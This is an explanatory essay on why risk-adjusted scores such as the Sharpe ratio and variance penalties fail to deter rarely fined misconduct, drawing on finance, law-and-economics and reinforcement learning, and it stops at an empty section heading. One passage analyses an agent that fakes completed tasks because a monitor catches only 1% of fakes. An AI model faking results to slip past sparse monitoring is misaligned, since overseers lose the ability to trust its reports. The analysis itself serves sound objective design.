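# Why variance-penalized objectives fail to deter rarely punished misconduct

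## What risk-adjusted objectives measure and what they leave out

A risk-adjusted objective is a score that rises with the average return from an activity and falls with the variability of that return. Investors use such scores to choose portfolios and rank fund managers, and machine learning researchers use them to train software that makes decisions under uncertainty. The scores can fail to deter misconduct that brings small, steady returns and that regulators punish rarely and late.

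A bank salesperson may, for example, sell insurance to customers who have no use for it. Each sale brings a commission, and the commissions vary little from month to month. A regulator may fine the bank years later or may never find out. Unless and until a fine comes, the salesperson earns more on average than an honest colleague, with no more variability, so a variance-penalized score ranks the salesperson higher. De Pascalis (2019), in *Conduct Risk*, counts pay by sales volume among the causes of unsuitable selling. Reducing that pay to penalize variability would change little as long as no fine reached the salesperson's own record.

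### Two common scores

William Sharpe, a financial economist, introduced the Sharpe ratio in 1966 to judge mutual fund managers. It compares a fund with the risk-free rate, which is the return on a safe asset such as a short-term government bill:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of the excess return

The standard deviation measures how far a month's return typically lies from the average, and the variance is its square. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 0.5% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls the ratio the industry standard for risk-adjusted return and distinguishes a forward-looking version, based on the returns an investor expects, from a historical version, based on the returns the fund earned. Rankings of managers by past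 performance use the historical version. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) note in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* that mutual funds report the ratio every year.

The variance-penalized objective subtracts where the Sharpe ratio divides:

Score = expected return − λ × variance of return

Whoever sets the objective chooses the constant λ, which determines how heavily variance is penalized. For the same fund, with returns written as decimals and λ set to 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points a month, which leaves a score of 0.3%. If the standard deviation doubled to 4%, the penalty would quadruple to 0.8 points and exceed the whole average return. An audit should check the units first, because λ must be 0.05 to express the same preference when returns are in percentages, and a λ copied from one convention to the other is wrong by a factor of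 a hundred.

The formula comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper on portfolio selection, where an investor seeks the highest expected return with variance kept under a ceiling. In *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) describe the form that subtracts a variance penalty from expected return as a very popular variant, and call Markowitz's approach the dominant quantitative method for building portfolios in practice. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) presents both forms and gives 8% volatility as an example of a ceiling.

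The same conduct can affect the two scores differently. A manager who borrows at the risk-free rate to double every position doubles both the average excess return and the standard deviation, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.25. The same change lowers the variance-penalized score of the fund above from 0.3% to 0.2% at λ = 5. A Sharpe ratio target therefore does not limit the scale of an activity, good or bad, while a variance penalty does.

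### What variance counts as risk

Both scores treat a month far above the average exactly like a month equally far below it. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which firms in each industry will do better over the coming year, buys those, and bets against the rest. On US data from 1981 to 1999, this analyst never has a losing year. Yet a fund that split its money equally among such analysts in every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varied from year to year.

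Boyd and colleagues accept that variance treats returns above and below the mean alike and ignores other features of the return distribution, such as how thick its tails are. They argue that this seldom matters in practice. If returns are normally distributed, maximizing the variance-penalized score is the same as maximizing expected utility for one standard kind of cautious investor. They also cite work in which a richer model of returns performed no better on practical problems, and they say that small academic examples can make the method look bad but rarely resemble real portfolios.

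That defence holds up reasonably well for an investor who picks among ordinary shares and bonds, whose returns nobody has shaped to improve the investor's score. It is much weaker when the person being evaluated can shape the returns. Goetzmann and colleagues show how a manager with no skill can raise a Sharpe ratio by selling insurance against extreme market moves, collecting a steady premium and accepting a rare large loss. Misconduct that is rarely fined has the same pattern of returns, and Kidd's caution that the ratio does not suit asymmetric returns applies to both.

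### Harm, penalty and record

An objective can deter misconduct only through the numbers used to calculate it. Three amounts are easily confused: the harm done to other people, the penalty that falls on the actor (fines, compensation, or a lost job), and the penalty included in the data used to calculate the score. In the salesperson's case, the harm is the money customers spend on cover they cannot use. Oxera's *Conduct risk management* (2019) gives the example of banks that sold payment protection insurance to people without jobs.

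These amounts can differ widely. De Pascalis cites an estimate that UK banks paid £71 billion in fines, legal fees and compensation for misconduct in the decade after the financial crisis. That figure measures penalties, so it leaves out the losses of customers who never received redress and includes legal fees that compensated nobody. It also doesn't show how much of the total was counted in the performance record of any branch, manager or salesperson, since a bank may book all its penalties centrally, years after it paid the bonuses.

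Regulators have used the term "conduct risk" for both the harm to customers and the penalty to the firm. The UK Financial Services Authority, which coined the term, meant harm to customers. Its chairman, Adair Turner, wrote in the foreword to its *Retail Conduct Risk Outlook 2011* of "the risk that firm behaviour will result in poor outcomes for customers". In guidance for company directors, the regulator similarly referred to firms treating retail customers unfairly. The European Banking Authority, by contrast, defines conduct risk as the risk of losses to the institution from an inappropriate supply of financial services. De Pascalis regards the conflict as unresolved and thinks it leaves firms unsure what they are supposed to manage.

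The choice between these meanings of conduct risk matters to anyone who sets an objective. Szendrey, Szini and Tomsics (2018), writing from the Hungarian central bank in *Regulatory Focus on Conduct Risk*, adopt the European definition and observe that the losses a bank can quantify are mostly fines and payments to customers. On that definition, a harmful practice that nobody will ever punish or complain about carries almost no conduct risk. The wider meaning is the useful one for an audit because it covers the risk that a firm's or agent's behaviour harms others, whether or not the harm is ever penalized.

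Measured risk is the variability in recorded returns or rewards, and it is the only kind of risk that a Sharpe ratio or a variance penalty captures. It can be low while true financial risk is high, even where no customer is involved. Goetzmann and colleagues recount the case of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. The ratio was apparently high partly because the fund sold options that would lose it a lot of money if US share indices fell sharply. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million. With misconduct, the gap between measured and true risk can be even wider, because the victims' losses may never appear in the accounts.

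### The same scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and selects an action using a rule called its policy. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run, or episode, tends to rise. Specialists call this total the return, which makes the financial formulas easy to carry over. A safety cost is a second number that the designer attaches to harmful or dangerous events, such as collisions.

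Designers usually ask the agent to maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a threshold. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that this is a weaker demand than safety at every step, because an average can stay under the threshold while single episodes go badly wrong. Sometimes the designer cannot write the cost down, and the agent must work with a learned estimate of it, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026).

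Variance penalties have a long history in this field. Tamar and colleagues developed training methods for the Sharpe ratio and for a ceiling on variance, partly because people in finance and process control already used such criteria. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) still includes the Sharpe ratio and a mean-variance score among the objectives it compares. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) use the variance-penalized objective defined above, with β in place of λ. In a case study on superconductor manufacturing, one of their methods cut the variability of the product's critical current by 74%. Variance is a sensible measure there because the goal is consistency from one stretch of product to the next.

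A variance penalty may fail to deter misconduct for two reasons. First, a variance penalty on reward has no effect on a separate safety cost unless the designer subtracts that cost from the reward. Second, the variance in the formula is an estimate. Panda and colleagues derive theirs from fluctuations in the agent's value estimates during training, then clip it at a maximum. Their proof that training converges requires only that the estimate stay bounded, so it can hold even where the estimate differs from the true variance. That may be an acceptable simplification for a steady manufacturing process, but if a penalty never occurred during training, it caused no fluctuations and the estimate can't account for it.

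### A running example

A pair of investment strategies makes these distinctions concrete. All returns are monthly and above the risk-free rate.

| | Honest strategy | Strategy with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Average return before any fine | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Standard deviation before any fine | 2% | 2% |
| Fine (F) | none | 60% of capital |
| Penalty probability (p) | 0 | 1/240 a month |

The fine is independent of the market and of earlier fines, and the strategy continues afterwards on the same terms. On average, a fine comes once every 240 months, or twenty years. An otherwise average month with a fine shows a 59% loss. In every other month, the misconduct shows up only as an extra half percentage point of return, and a record without a fine has the same expected standard deviation as an honest one. The example can be read as a reinforcement learning problem in which each month is an episode,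 the monthly return is its reward, and the fine is a large negative reward.

The table has no entry for customers' losses, which could equal the extra 0.5% or be many times larger without changing either score. A recorded fine does affect the scores, by lowering the average and raising the variance. A break-even calculation shows how large λ must be for the honest strategy to score higher, assuming that the score includes the full fine at its true probability.

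In practice the charge for misconduct can go missing in several ways:

- A legal maximum or the limits of what the actor can pay may cap the fine, however great the harm.
- The fine may be so rare that a track record of ordinary length contains no example of it.
- The fine may arrive after the evaluator has already scored the strategy and paid out the bonus, or after training has ended.
- A firm may pool fines across many branches or traders, which turns a rare large loss into a small and steady cost with hardly any variance.
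- Nobody may detect the misconduct or label it as harmful, in which case no penalty ever enters the data.

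## Calculating what a variance penalty charges for a rare fine

Suppose the evaluator knows the penalty probability p and the fine F exactly, and the full fine enters the record of whoever committed the misconduct. Real evaluators never know this much, but this case shows the most deterrence a variance penalty can provide.

Let g be the extra return that misconduct brings each period before any fine. In the running example g is 0.5 percentage points a month. The fine takes pF off the average return, and it also adds to the variance. A loss that equals F with probability p, and zero otherwise, has a mean square of pF² and a squared mean of p²F². Its variance is the difference between them, p(1 − p)F². Because the fine is independent of the market, this amount adds to the variance that the honest and dishonest strategies share. The shared parts cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score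 from the other, which leaves the deterrence inequality:

Misconduct pays only if g > pF + λp(1 − p)F²

The right-hand side is the charge for misconduct, which is the expected fine, pF, plus a variance charge. A risk-neutral actor cares only about the average, so λ is zero and only the expected fine counts. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) bases its survey on that simpler condition, under which a person commits a harmful act when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it.

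Taking out the common factor gives a form that is easier to use in an audit:

Charge = pF × [1 + λ(1 − p)F]

The score deducts the expected fine multiplied by the term in brackets, which depends on the size of the fine and hardly at all on its rarity. In the running example, with returns as decimals and λ = 5, that term is 1 + 5 × 0.996 × 0.6, or about 4. The score therefore deducts about 1% a month for an expected fine of 0.25% a month, which is twice what the misconduct earns. The deduction would be larger if fines tended to arrive in months when the market was down, because losses that coincide increase the variance.

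### Why a rarer fine can deter more

For a fully informed evaluator, variance does reflect rare events, contrary to a common claim. If the expected fine stays at 0.25% a month while the fine becomes rarer and larger, the variance penalty rises, because the bracket grows with F while the amount in front of it stays the same.

| Average wait for a fine | Fine, as a share of capital | Expected fine a month | Variance charge at λ = 5 | Total charge |
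|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.28% |
| 5 years | 15% | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| 10 years | 30% | 0.25% | 0.37% | 0.62% |
| 20 years | 60% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.00% |

Misconduct earns an extra 0.5% a month, so a risk-neutral actor would choose it in all four rows. An actor maximizing the variance-penalized score would choose it only in the first two.

The same effect appears in an example from *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), which compares a $4,000 fine that offenders pay 25% of the time with a $10,000 fine that they pay 10% of the time. Both cost $1,000 on average, so a risk-neutral offender would be indifferent between them. The second has three times the variance, so it is the stronger deterrent for anyone who maximizes a variance-penalized score with any positive λ.

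Cutting the fine therefore lowers the charge more than cutting detection by the same proportion. In the running example, at λ = 5, halving the frequency of fines would lower the charge from 1.00% to 0.50% a month, while halving the size of the fine would lower it to 0.31%.

### Break-even fines in the running example

After subtracting the expected fine, the misconduct strategy earns an average of 0.75% a month. The fine raises its variance from 0.0004 to about 0.0019, and its standard deviation from 2% to 4.35%. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.75 / 4.35, or about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the honest strategy. At λ = 5, the honest strategy scores 0.3% and the misconduct strategy about −0.2%. The two scores are equal at λ = 1.67, and the honest strategy scores higher at any larger λ.

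An auditor can also ask how large a fine the objective needs. Setting the charge equal to g and solving for F gives the break-even fine:

F* = [−1 + √(1 + 4λ(1 − p)g/p)] / [2λ(1 − p)]

With p at 1/240, deterring a manager who maximizes the variance-penalized score takes a fine of about 40% of capital at λ = 5 and about 70% at λ = 1. Deterring a Sharpe maximizer takes about 41%. A fine of less than half the fund's capital would therefore deter a manager who knew the odds and maximized either the Sharpe ratio or the variance-penalized score at λ = 5. Deterring a risk-neutral manager takes a fine of g/p, which is 120% of capital, so no fine limited to the fund's capital could do it.

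The gap between the two break-even fines widens as fines become rarer. When p halves, the risk-neutral break-even fine doubles from 120% to 240%, while the variance-penalized break-even fine rises from 40% to 60% at λ = 5. For very small p, the variance-penalized fine grows only in proportion to the square root of 1/p.

A break-even fine is just large enough to cancel the actor's gain. Polinsky and Shavell instead recommend a fine of h/p, where h is the harm to others, because they want people to refrain whenever the harm exceeds the gain. If customers lost 2% of the fund's capital a month to misconduct that earned the fund 0.5%, the recommended fine would be four times the risk-neutral break-even fine. The break-even fine doesn't measure the harm, but it is enough for an evaluator who only wants the honest strategy to rank first.

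### The economic case for rare, severe penalties

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) made the classic argument for such penalties. Police, prosecutors and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society little because it only transfers money. Halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine leaves a risk-neutral offender's calculation unchanged and saves much of the cost of enforcement. If offenders dislike risk, the change also reduces offences. Becker concluded that for both kinds of offender the cheapest policy would combine a probability close to zero with a very severe punishment. A variance-penalized objective makes its user dislike risk by construction, so the table above is an instance of Becker's argument.

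*The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) showed that the best fine may be below the maximum, with more spending on detection, if people are risk-averse and society counts the burden of bearing risk as a loss. Some people will commit the act anyway, and a huge, rare fine exposes them to a risk they find very burdensome. This objection concerns the welfare of people who are fined, and a given fine still deters a risk-averse person more than a risk-neutral one.

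Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extended the result to acts that nobody should commit, such as tax evasion, and calculated how much less enforcement is needed when offenders are risk-averse. In one example, each person has wealth of 12, the act does harm of 1, and most offenders gain 0.1 from it. If those offenders are risk-neutral, deterring them takes a fine of 12.01 with a probability of 0.0083. If they are risk-averse, the best policy is a fine of 9.84 with a probability of 0.006, which lowers the expected fine from 0.1 to about 0.06. Kaplow used exponential utility, under which the burden of a large loss rises faster than under a variance penalty, but a variance penalty also lowers the expected fine needed for deterrence.

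Becker's result can hold even when people are not careful calculators. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) proves that it also holds under two theories that fit experiments on risky choice better than expected utility theory does. In rank-dependent utility, people distort probabilities, and in cumulative prospect theory they also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The paper also recasts the problem as one in which an employer chooses how closely to monitor and how severely to punish, and an employee chooses whether to exploit the employer's facilities. An evaluator who sets a performance score is in much the same position as the employer.

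Dhami and al-Nowaihi list several practical reasons why the policy may still fail: courts convict innocent people, officials may take bribes to acquit, the public may reject a punishment that looks disproportionate, and offenders go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is the most serious problem for risk-adjusted scores, since the whole argument depends on raising F as p falls.

### When the fine has a ceiling

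*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) assumes that no fine can exceed the offender's wealth. It shows that the best policy for risk-neutral offenders then sets the fine at that limit and still leaves some harmful acts undeterred. Adding imprisonment may be worthwhile once the fine reaches the limit. When the offender is an employee, the wealth that limits the fine may be much smaller than the firm's. An employee who has already spent last year's bonus can lose only this year's bonus and the job, however much the customers lost.

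Once F reaches its ceiling, the bracket in the charge stops growing while the expected fine in front of it goes on shrinking. The whole charge then falls to zero in proportion to p. The λ needed to deter misconduct is

λ = (g − pF) / [p(1 − p)F²]

which for small p is close to g/(pF²) and so grows like 1/p. With the fine held at 60% of capital, the evaluator needs a λ of 1.7 if a fine comes once in twenty years. The requirement is 5 at once in forty years, 15 at once in a century and 32 at once in two centuries.

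Raising λ that far also increases the penalty on honest variability. The honest strategy earns 0.5% a month with a variance of 0.0004, so its score is negative at any λ above 12.5, and a safe asset scores higher. If the manager must choose between honest investment, misconduct and the safe asset, and fines of 60% come less often than about once in 85 years, no value of λ puts honest investment first, because any λ high enough to rule out misconduct also rules out the honest strategy. A Sharpe ratio has no constant to adjust, and it ranks misconduct above honesty once the fine is rarer than about once in 37 years.

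In reinforcement learning the ceiling is often deliberate. Designers clip rewards, or limit them to a fixed range, so that one extreme episode does not destabilize training. Suppose a designer trains an agent on the running example and clips each month's return at −10%. An average month with a fine now counts as a loss of 10% instead of 59%, which reduces the effective fine to about 11 points. The charge at λ = 5 drops from 1.00% to about 0.07% a month, and the λ needed for deterrence rises from 1.7 to about 90. Ordinary months almost never reach −10%, so clipping would barely change the honest strategy's results, and a designer could easily overlook its effect on deterrence. A cap on the variance estimate, such as the one in Panda and colleagues' training method, can have a similar effect, because the variance charge can't exceed λ times the cap.

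An auditor should therefore compare the break-even fine with the largest loss the record can register. If the break-even fine is larger, the objective can't deter that misconduct at the current p and λ, however accurately the evaluator has estimated them.

### Pooling fines across desks

Diversification can remove the variance charge even when each fine is large and uncapped. Suppose a firm has 100 trading desks of equal size, all following the misconduct strategy. The desks share the same market risk, but the regulator fines each one independently. Each month, a desk has a 1/240 chance of being fined 60% of its capital.

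The firm's average return is still 0.75%. Its market variance is still 0.0004, because the desks gain and lose together, but its variance from fines falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.000015, because the average of 100 independent losses varies much less than a single loss. The firm's standard deviation is 2.04% and its Sharpe ratio is about 0.37, well above an honest firm's 0.25. At λ = 5, the expected fine and the penalty on the added variance together subtract 0.26% a month from the firm's score, and nearly all of that is the expected fine. λ would have to be about 167 for an honest firm to score higher.

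When a firm is fined about every two and a half months on average, its board might well come to treat fines as a running cost. Kaplow notes that if individual offenders could insure against the fine at a fair price, they would all buy full cover and behave as though they were risk-neutral. A firm gets that cover without an insurer by pooling the risk across its desks.

Correlated fines restore the charge. If ρ is the correlation between fines on any two desks and n is the number of desks, the variance from fines is

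p(1 − p)F² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part of the bracket shrinks toward zero as the firm adds desks, but the first part remains. With 100 desks, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the Sharpe ratio of misconduct from 0.37 to 0.32. At a correlation of about 0.33, the ratio falls to 0.25, the same as for honesty, and at a correlation of 1 it returns to 0.17. For fines this rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second desk is fined in the same month as a first. The firm-level score therefore deters misconduct if, when one desk is fined, each other desk has at least a one-in-three chance of being fined that month. This might happen if the regulator responded to the first case by investigating the whole firm. If the regulator instead takes up cases one at a time over many years, misconduct gets a higher Sharpe ratio than honesty.

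These figures describe the firm's score. A desk that pays its own fines still has a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 and a reason to avoid misconduct. It has almost no such reason if the firm splits every fine equally among all its desks. If only one desk then misbehaves, it keeps its extra 0.5% a month and bears one hundredth of its own fines, a charge of less than 0.003% a month. Sharing the fines removes most of the expected fine from the desk's calculation, as well as the variance.

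A designer can make the same mistake in training by measuring the variance of average reward across batches of episodes. If each batch has 100 episodes with independent penalties, that variance is a hundredth of the variance of a single episode's reward.

### When honest work is the riskier choice

So far, honest and dishonest strategies have differed in variability only because misconduct adds the risk of a fine. In many tasks, though, the outcome of honest effort is uncertain, and cheating removes that uncertainty.

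Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.6 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The agent can also fake a result that always looks complete. A monitor catches 1% of fakes and gives them a reward of 0, so faking has an average reward of 0.99 and a variance of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

Without a variance penalty, cheating scores 0.39 more than honest work, and each unit of λ widens the gap by 0.23. At λ = 1, cheating scores 0.98 and honest work scores 0.36. At λ = 2.5, honest work scores zero, the same as refusing the task. Raising λ to make the agent more cautious would therefore strengthen its incentive to cheat.

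The inequality needs one more term to cover such cases. If V is the variance that misconduct removes, misconduct pays when

g > pF + λ[p(1 − p)F² − V]

A larger λ helps to deter misconduct only when the fine adds more variance than cheating removes. Here g is 0.4, the gap between certain success and a 60% chance of it, and F is the drop in reward when the monitor catches a fake. With p at 1% and V at 0.24, the bracket is positive only if F exceeds about 4.9, which means a caught fake must earn a reward below about −3.9. If F is smaller, increasing λ favors cheating. For honest work to score higher than cheating, F must be about 7.6 at λ = 1, or 40 with no variance penalty.

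The same comparison applies to people. A salesperson who looks for customers who need a product may have more variable monthly sales than one who sells to anybody. Before choosing λ, an evaluator should directly measure how much the results of honest work vary, because a variance penalty is largest for the people whose results vary most.

### Insider trading with explicit legal penalties

The calculations above treat p and F as fixed, but the size and timing of the misconduct can affect both. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) analyses an insider who knows an asset's value before a public announcement and chooses how fast to buy or sell. The insider hides among many ordinary traders. A regulator watches throughout, and its chance of successfully prosecuting at any moment rises with the insider's rate of trading.

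A prosecution ends the trading and takes away the illegal profit. The insider also faces civil penalties, which are a multiple of the profit, and criminal penalties, which depend on the trades. The insider is risk-neutral and maximizes expected profit minus expected penalties, so the decision depends on a more elaborate version of pF, with no variance penalty.

The threat of prosecution restrains trading in the model, but unevenly over time. When the regulator's diligence is constant, the insider trades faster and faster as the announcement approaches, because there is little time left to be caught. In another version, the regulator becomes worse at noticing small trades and concentrates its penalties on the largest ones. The insider then trades at a steady pace, and can trade more as the penalties become more concentrated. Raising the general level of criminal penalties still reduces trading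 in this version, but Qiao and Xia conclude that higher penalties cannot make up for a decline in detection. If penalties are purely civil, the model determines how much the insider trades in total but not when.

*Wealth or Stealth?* (2025), an earlier model of the same problem, implies prosecution probabilities close to the 15% average detection rate that Patel and Putniņš estimated in 2021. At that rate, a risk-neutral insider who must return the profit if caught is deterred only if the further penalty exceeds 5.7 times the profit. If the further penalty is three times the profit, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4, or 60% of the profit, so the insider keeps 40% on average.

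Adding a variance penalty to this calculation limits the amount of insider trading without stopping it. Because the fine is proportional to the profit, the variance penalty grows with the square of the profit, while the expected net gain grows only in proportion to it. At λ = 5 and with the same legal penalties, insider trading raises the score as long as the profit is below about 3.9% of capital, and raises it most at about 2%. A fund that maximized this score would commit many small violations and avoid large ones. If the regulator detected each violation independently, spreading them over many trades would reduce the variance penalty further, as pooling across desks does.

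Any fine that shrinks with the offence has this weakness. A fixed minimum penalty would avoid it, because the charge for a small violation would no longer fall towards zero.

### Whether rare, severe fines deter people

The inequality implies that a fully informed, variance-penalized actor responds more to the size of a fine than to its probability. Real offenders seem to do the opposite. Becker reported a widespread belief among judges that the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment, and cited early studies of seven serious crimes in US states that supported this belief. He inferred, as his theory required, that offenders on balance like risk.

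Later reviews support the observation more firmly than the explanation. *The People versus Behavioral Science* describes the evidence that the certainty of punishment improves compliance as far more convincing than the evidence that severity does. *How to Punish a Corporation* agrees that certainty matters more, but considers research on the deterrence of individual crime largely inconclusive, and reports that most studies find no benefit from harsher sentences. Much of this research concerns imprisonment and the death penalty, so it is weak evidence about a bank whose compliance staff can estimate p and F and multiply them.

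A penalty of any size may also fail because people do not connect it with the act that caused it. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits*, had 267 people from 24 countries play a game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. After some rounds, clicks on one planet began to attract pirates, and on average those clicks then lost players more points than they earned. For some players, the attacks were rare and took 40% of their points. For the rest, the attacks were four times as frequent and took 10%, so both groups had the same expected loss.

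The players had to work out which planet caused the attacks. Some learned this from experience and changed their behaviour. Others changed only after the researchers told them which planet was to blame, and some carried on even then. The players who changed only once they were told are the most relevant to the deterrence inequality, which assumes that the actor already knows p and F. An evaluator who has to estimate p and F from a short track record may be no better informed than those players were before the explanation.

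## Checking whether a track record could reveal the fine

An evaluator who does not know the penalty probability p or the fine F has to estimate them from a track record, and most records of ordinary length contain no fine to learn from. If every month carries the same chance of a fine and fines arrive independently, then

Chance of no fine in n months = (1 − p)^n

In the running example p is 1/240, so 86% of three-year records contain no fine. Such a record has an average return near 1.0% a month and a standard deviation near 2%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio is near 0.5. That is twice the honest strategy's 0.25 and about three times the misconduct strategy's true ratio of 0.17. Ordinary market luck moves a three-year estimate of the ratio by about 0.17 in either direction.

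A larger λ does not help if the track record contains no fine, because the misconduct then adds no variance to penalize. The break-even λ of 1.67 applies only if the evaluator knows p and F.

The remaining 14% of three-year records make the score too low. A single fine in 36 months lowers the average return to about −0.7% a month and raises the standard deviation to about 10%. At λ = 5 the score is then close to −6%, while the true score is −0.2%. These errors cancel on average across all possible records, so the scoring rule is unbiased. But the evaluator has only one record, which is six times as likely to make the misconduct's score too high as too low.

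A track record must run for about 60 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one fine. Even then, it may be too short to rank the strategies correctly. A 60-year record contains three fines on average, but one record in five contains one or none, and with a single fine in 60 years misconduct still has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.31. Daily reporting would not reduce the number of years needed, because the chance of a fine on each day is correspondingly smaller.

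Delay makes the fine even harder to detect, since n should count only the months in which a fine for this conduct could have arrived. If the regulator takes at least two years to bring a case, a three-year record covers just one year of exposure, and 95% of such records are clean. Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, calls risk measures based on returns "completely ineffective" for new managers and funds with short track records. The same formula gives the chance that a batch of training episodes contains no penalty.

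### What a clean record rules out

A clean record is still some evidence about p, because frequent fines would probably have shown up. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the solution is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials with no event, the event's rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

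| Length of record | Chance of no fine, if fines come once in 20 years | Highest rate of fines that a clean record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | one a year |
| 5 years | 78% | one every 20 months |
| 10 years | 61% | one every 3.3 years |
| 20 years | 37% | one every 6.7 years |
| 60 years | 5% | one every 20 years |

The limit of 3/n is only an upper bound on p, and an evaluator who used it as an estimate would heavily penalize new, honest managers for having short records. After three clean years, even with F known to be 60% of capital and λ at 5, the charge for misconduct could be anything from zero to about 19% a month. A clean record also gives no information about F. At λ = 5, misconduct actually scores higher only if fines come less than once in 40 years, and it would take about 120 clean years to establish that.

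Estimating p precisely takes longer still. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate a 5% annual probability, about that of a fine that comes once in twenty years, to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Assuming normally distributed returns would make the estimate look more precise, but Lo points out that hedge fund returns are far from normal, with more extreme outcomes than the assumption allows.

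A firm can get more data by combining its desks' records. If twenty desks engage in the same conduct for three years and the regulator fines them independently, their 720 desk-months provide as much information about p as 60 years of records from one desk. The firm should therefore combine the records when it estimates p, but charge each desk's fines to that desk's own score, because sharing the fines removes the deterrent. Correlated fines reduce the effective number of observations, but missing records are a bigger problem. Lo notes that few hedge fund databases keep closed funds' histories. If a fine usually closes the firm, a database of surviving firms will contain hardly any fines, however many firms it covers.

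### Payoffs that maximize the Sharpe ratio

A different problem arises even with unlimited data. Goetzmann and colleagues asked what pattern of returns a manager with no skill should choose to get the highest possible Sharpe ratio. They supposed that the manager can buy or sell a claim on every possible market outcome. Let a be the actual probability of an outcome, and let m be the probability implied by market prices, which is the price of a claim paying $1 in that outcome with interest removed. The best excess return in each outcome is

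x = x̄ + (x̄ / S²) × (1 − m/a)

where x̄ is the average excess return the manager wants and S is the highest achievable Sharpe ratio. S² equals the sum of m²/a over all outcomes, minus 1.

Under the formula, the manager should sell whatever the market overprices. Investors pay more for protection against a crash than its actual probability would justify, so m/a is high in a crash and the manager should take a large loss there in exchange for the premium. Claims on a boom are cheap, but the manager should hold only a limited amount of them, because a very high return adds too much to the standard deviation for what it adds to the mean. The resulting distribution has a long, fat left tail and a right tail cut off at x̄ + x̄/S², the highest possible payoff.

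A made-up market with three outcomes shows the arithmetic. With x̄ at 0.5% a month, S² comes to 0.0625.

| Outcome | Actual probability (a) | Market-implied probability (m) | Best excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5% | 10% | −7.5% |
| Ordinary month | 75% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Boom | 20% | 15% | 2.5% |

The standard deviation is 2% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.25, the same as for the honest strategy in the running example. An evaluator who knew only the true mean and variance of each strategy's returns could not tell the two strategies apart.

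In realistic markets the gain in the true ratio is modest. The S&P 500 index of large US companies had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.450 from 1926 to 2000, and Goetzmann and colleagues found that the best payoff would raise it to 0.474 if returns were normally distributed. With less conservative assumptions and returns measured yearly, the ratio rose from 0.631 to 0.748, and a manager could reach 0.743 with two kinds of option.

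Short records can exaggerate the ratio far more. In the three-outcome market, 54% of one-year records contain no crash. The monthly Sharpe ratio for those records, calculated from their average returns and variances, is about 1.1, more than four times the true figure. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that years of data may still be a small sample for such strategies.

If the true ratio is misleading, more data cannot help, and the evaluator needs another measure, such as the manipulation-proof performance measure. Better estimates of p and F would be enough if the true ratio is sound but the sample is short. This is the case in the running example, where the true ratio of 0.17 is below the honest one. The true ratio would become misleading if fines came less than once in 37 years, or if the firm pooled them.

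The loss at Integral Investment Management, the Dallas fund that boasted of its Sharpe ratio, probably involved both problems. According to a newspaper account quoted by Goetzmann and colleagues, the fund's manager told museum officials to expect 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%. Selling such protection is lawful, and an investor who understands the terms may want the premium. Whether the manager does anything wrong depends on what he or she tells investors. Misconduct, by contrast, harms somebody in every month it continues, including months with good returns. The example therefore illustrates the statistical difficulty of detecting misconduct, but a judgement about the manager's honesty can't be carried over to it.

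Goetzmann and colleagues also found that if a manager's average excess return is negative partway through an evaluation period, the best way to raise the Sharpe ratio for the whole period is to borrow heavily and scale up every position. One fine in the first three years leaves the misconduct strategy with a negative average, so a manager judged on the Sharpe ratio would then have a reason to take larger positions, in misconduct or in anything else.

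### Capital Decimation Partners

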